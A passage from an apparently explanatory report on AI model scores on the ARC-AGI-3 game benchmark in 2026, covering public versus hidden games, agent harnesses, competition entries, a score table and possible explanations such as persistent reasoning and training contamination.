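The hidden games are harder, and the Foundation deliberately gave them rules that overlap little with those of the public games. So the same model in the same harness can score quite differently on the two sets. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

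Developers can also study the public games while they build an agent. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that researchers built general-purpose harnesses using three public games, and the Foundation then tested the harnesses on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but its score on bp35 stayed at 0%. The Foundation has also published a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human solutions.

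GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so their training data may include descriptions of the games. Rodionov's agents weren't given the games' names, but they could still have recognised a game from its first frame.

Finally, the reported scores aren't always comparable. The official tests on hidden games don't provide tools for writing and running code, while the strongest public results depend on them. Some developers also report only the best of two or more attempts at each game. Fox and colleagues' agent averaged 41.2% with GPT-5.5, but 60.1% when only the best of five attempts at each game counted. They report that Schema, another agent that writes the game as a program, reached 99.0% with the better of up to two attempts. *Schema* (2026) evaluates that agent only on the public games, because the Foundation doesn't release the hidden sets for general academic use.

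The competition gives better evidence that these methods work on hidden games. Entries must run without internet access on limited hardware, which rules out the leading commercial models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry built on a freely available Chinese model. It tests hypotheses about a game with a few actions at a time, and records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful programs in files. Nobody trained its weights on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, far above the 16.53% that *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports for another system. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning team scored 72.56%.

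### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The table shows the official scores of leading models in 2026. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted set-up, the harness uses features from the model's developer to keep the model's private reasoning between actions and to compact long histories.

| Month | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
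| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Faisal gives a slightly higher figure for Claude Fable 5.2, 81.2%, from results the Foundation released on 4 December.

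Much of the difference between the two columns comes from keeping the model's reasoning between actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, from none to maximum. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard set-up and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted one. GPT-6 Astra could evidently work out the games with very little effort when it didn't have to start its reasoning again after every action.

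The rise within the standard column needs a different explanation, which the Foundation bases on the models' notes. It credits Claude Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated games into algebra and worked out the equations for a reflection by itself. GPT-6 Astra went further and invented a shorthand for each game. In s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, it used a few words and numbers to record which mechanism to lengthen or shorten, and in what order. Such notes serve as a small world model that fits in the context and persists between actions.

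GPT-6 Astra also learned the games from less experience than people needed, taking fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the adapted set-up at maximum effort. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it plays about as efficiently as a person or better. It had expected AI systems able to finish the games to still need more exploration than people. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a code sandbox and the complete record from PRO-LONG, the model wrote simulators and planners for individual games without being asked. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and checked their predictions against the real frames.

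*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception limits scores more than planning does, which would mean that part of the rise in scores comes from models getting better at seeing objects in a grid of numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* rejects this because a better strategy was enough to raise Opus 4.6's score on tr87 from 0% to 97.1% with the same kind of input. But harnesses often let a model write programs that locate objects, which helps with perception as well as planning, so this result doesn't settle the question.

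Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. A company could generate huge numbers of imitations and train on them, which would be meta-learning on a task distribution close to the test. The Foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of ARC-AGI. In one of those tests, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number although the prompt never gave the colour code. The Foundation made the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones partly to prevent this. The published scores can't show how much of the rise comes from such training and how much from better general reasoning.

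The games also suit agents that write simulators. They are deterministic and turn-based and have fixed rules, so a program can reproduce a game exactly. A kitchen simulator would have to account for slippery pots, cupboards that stick and people who move things.
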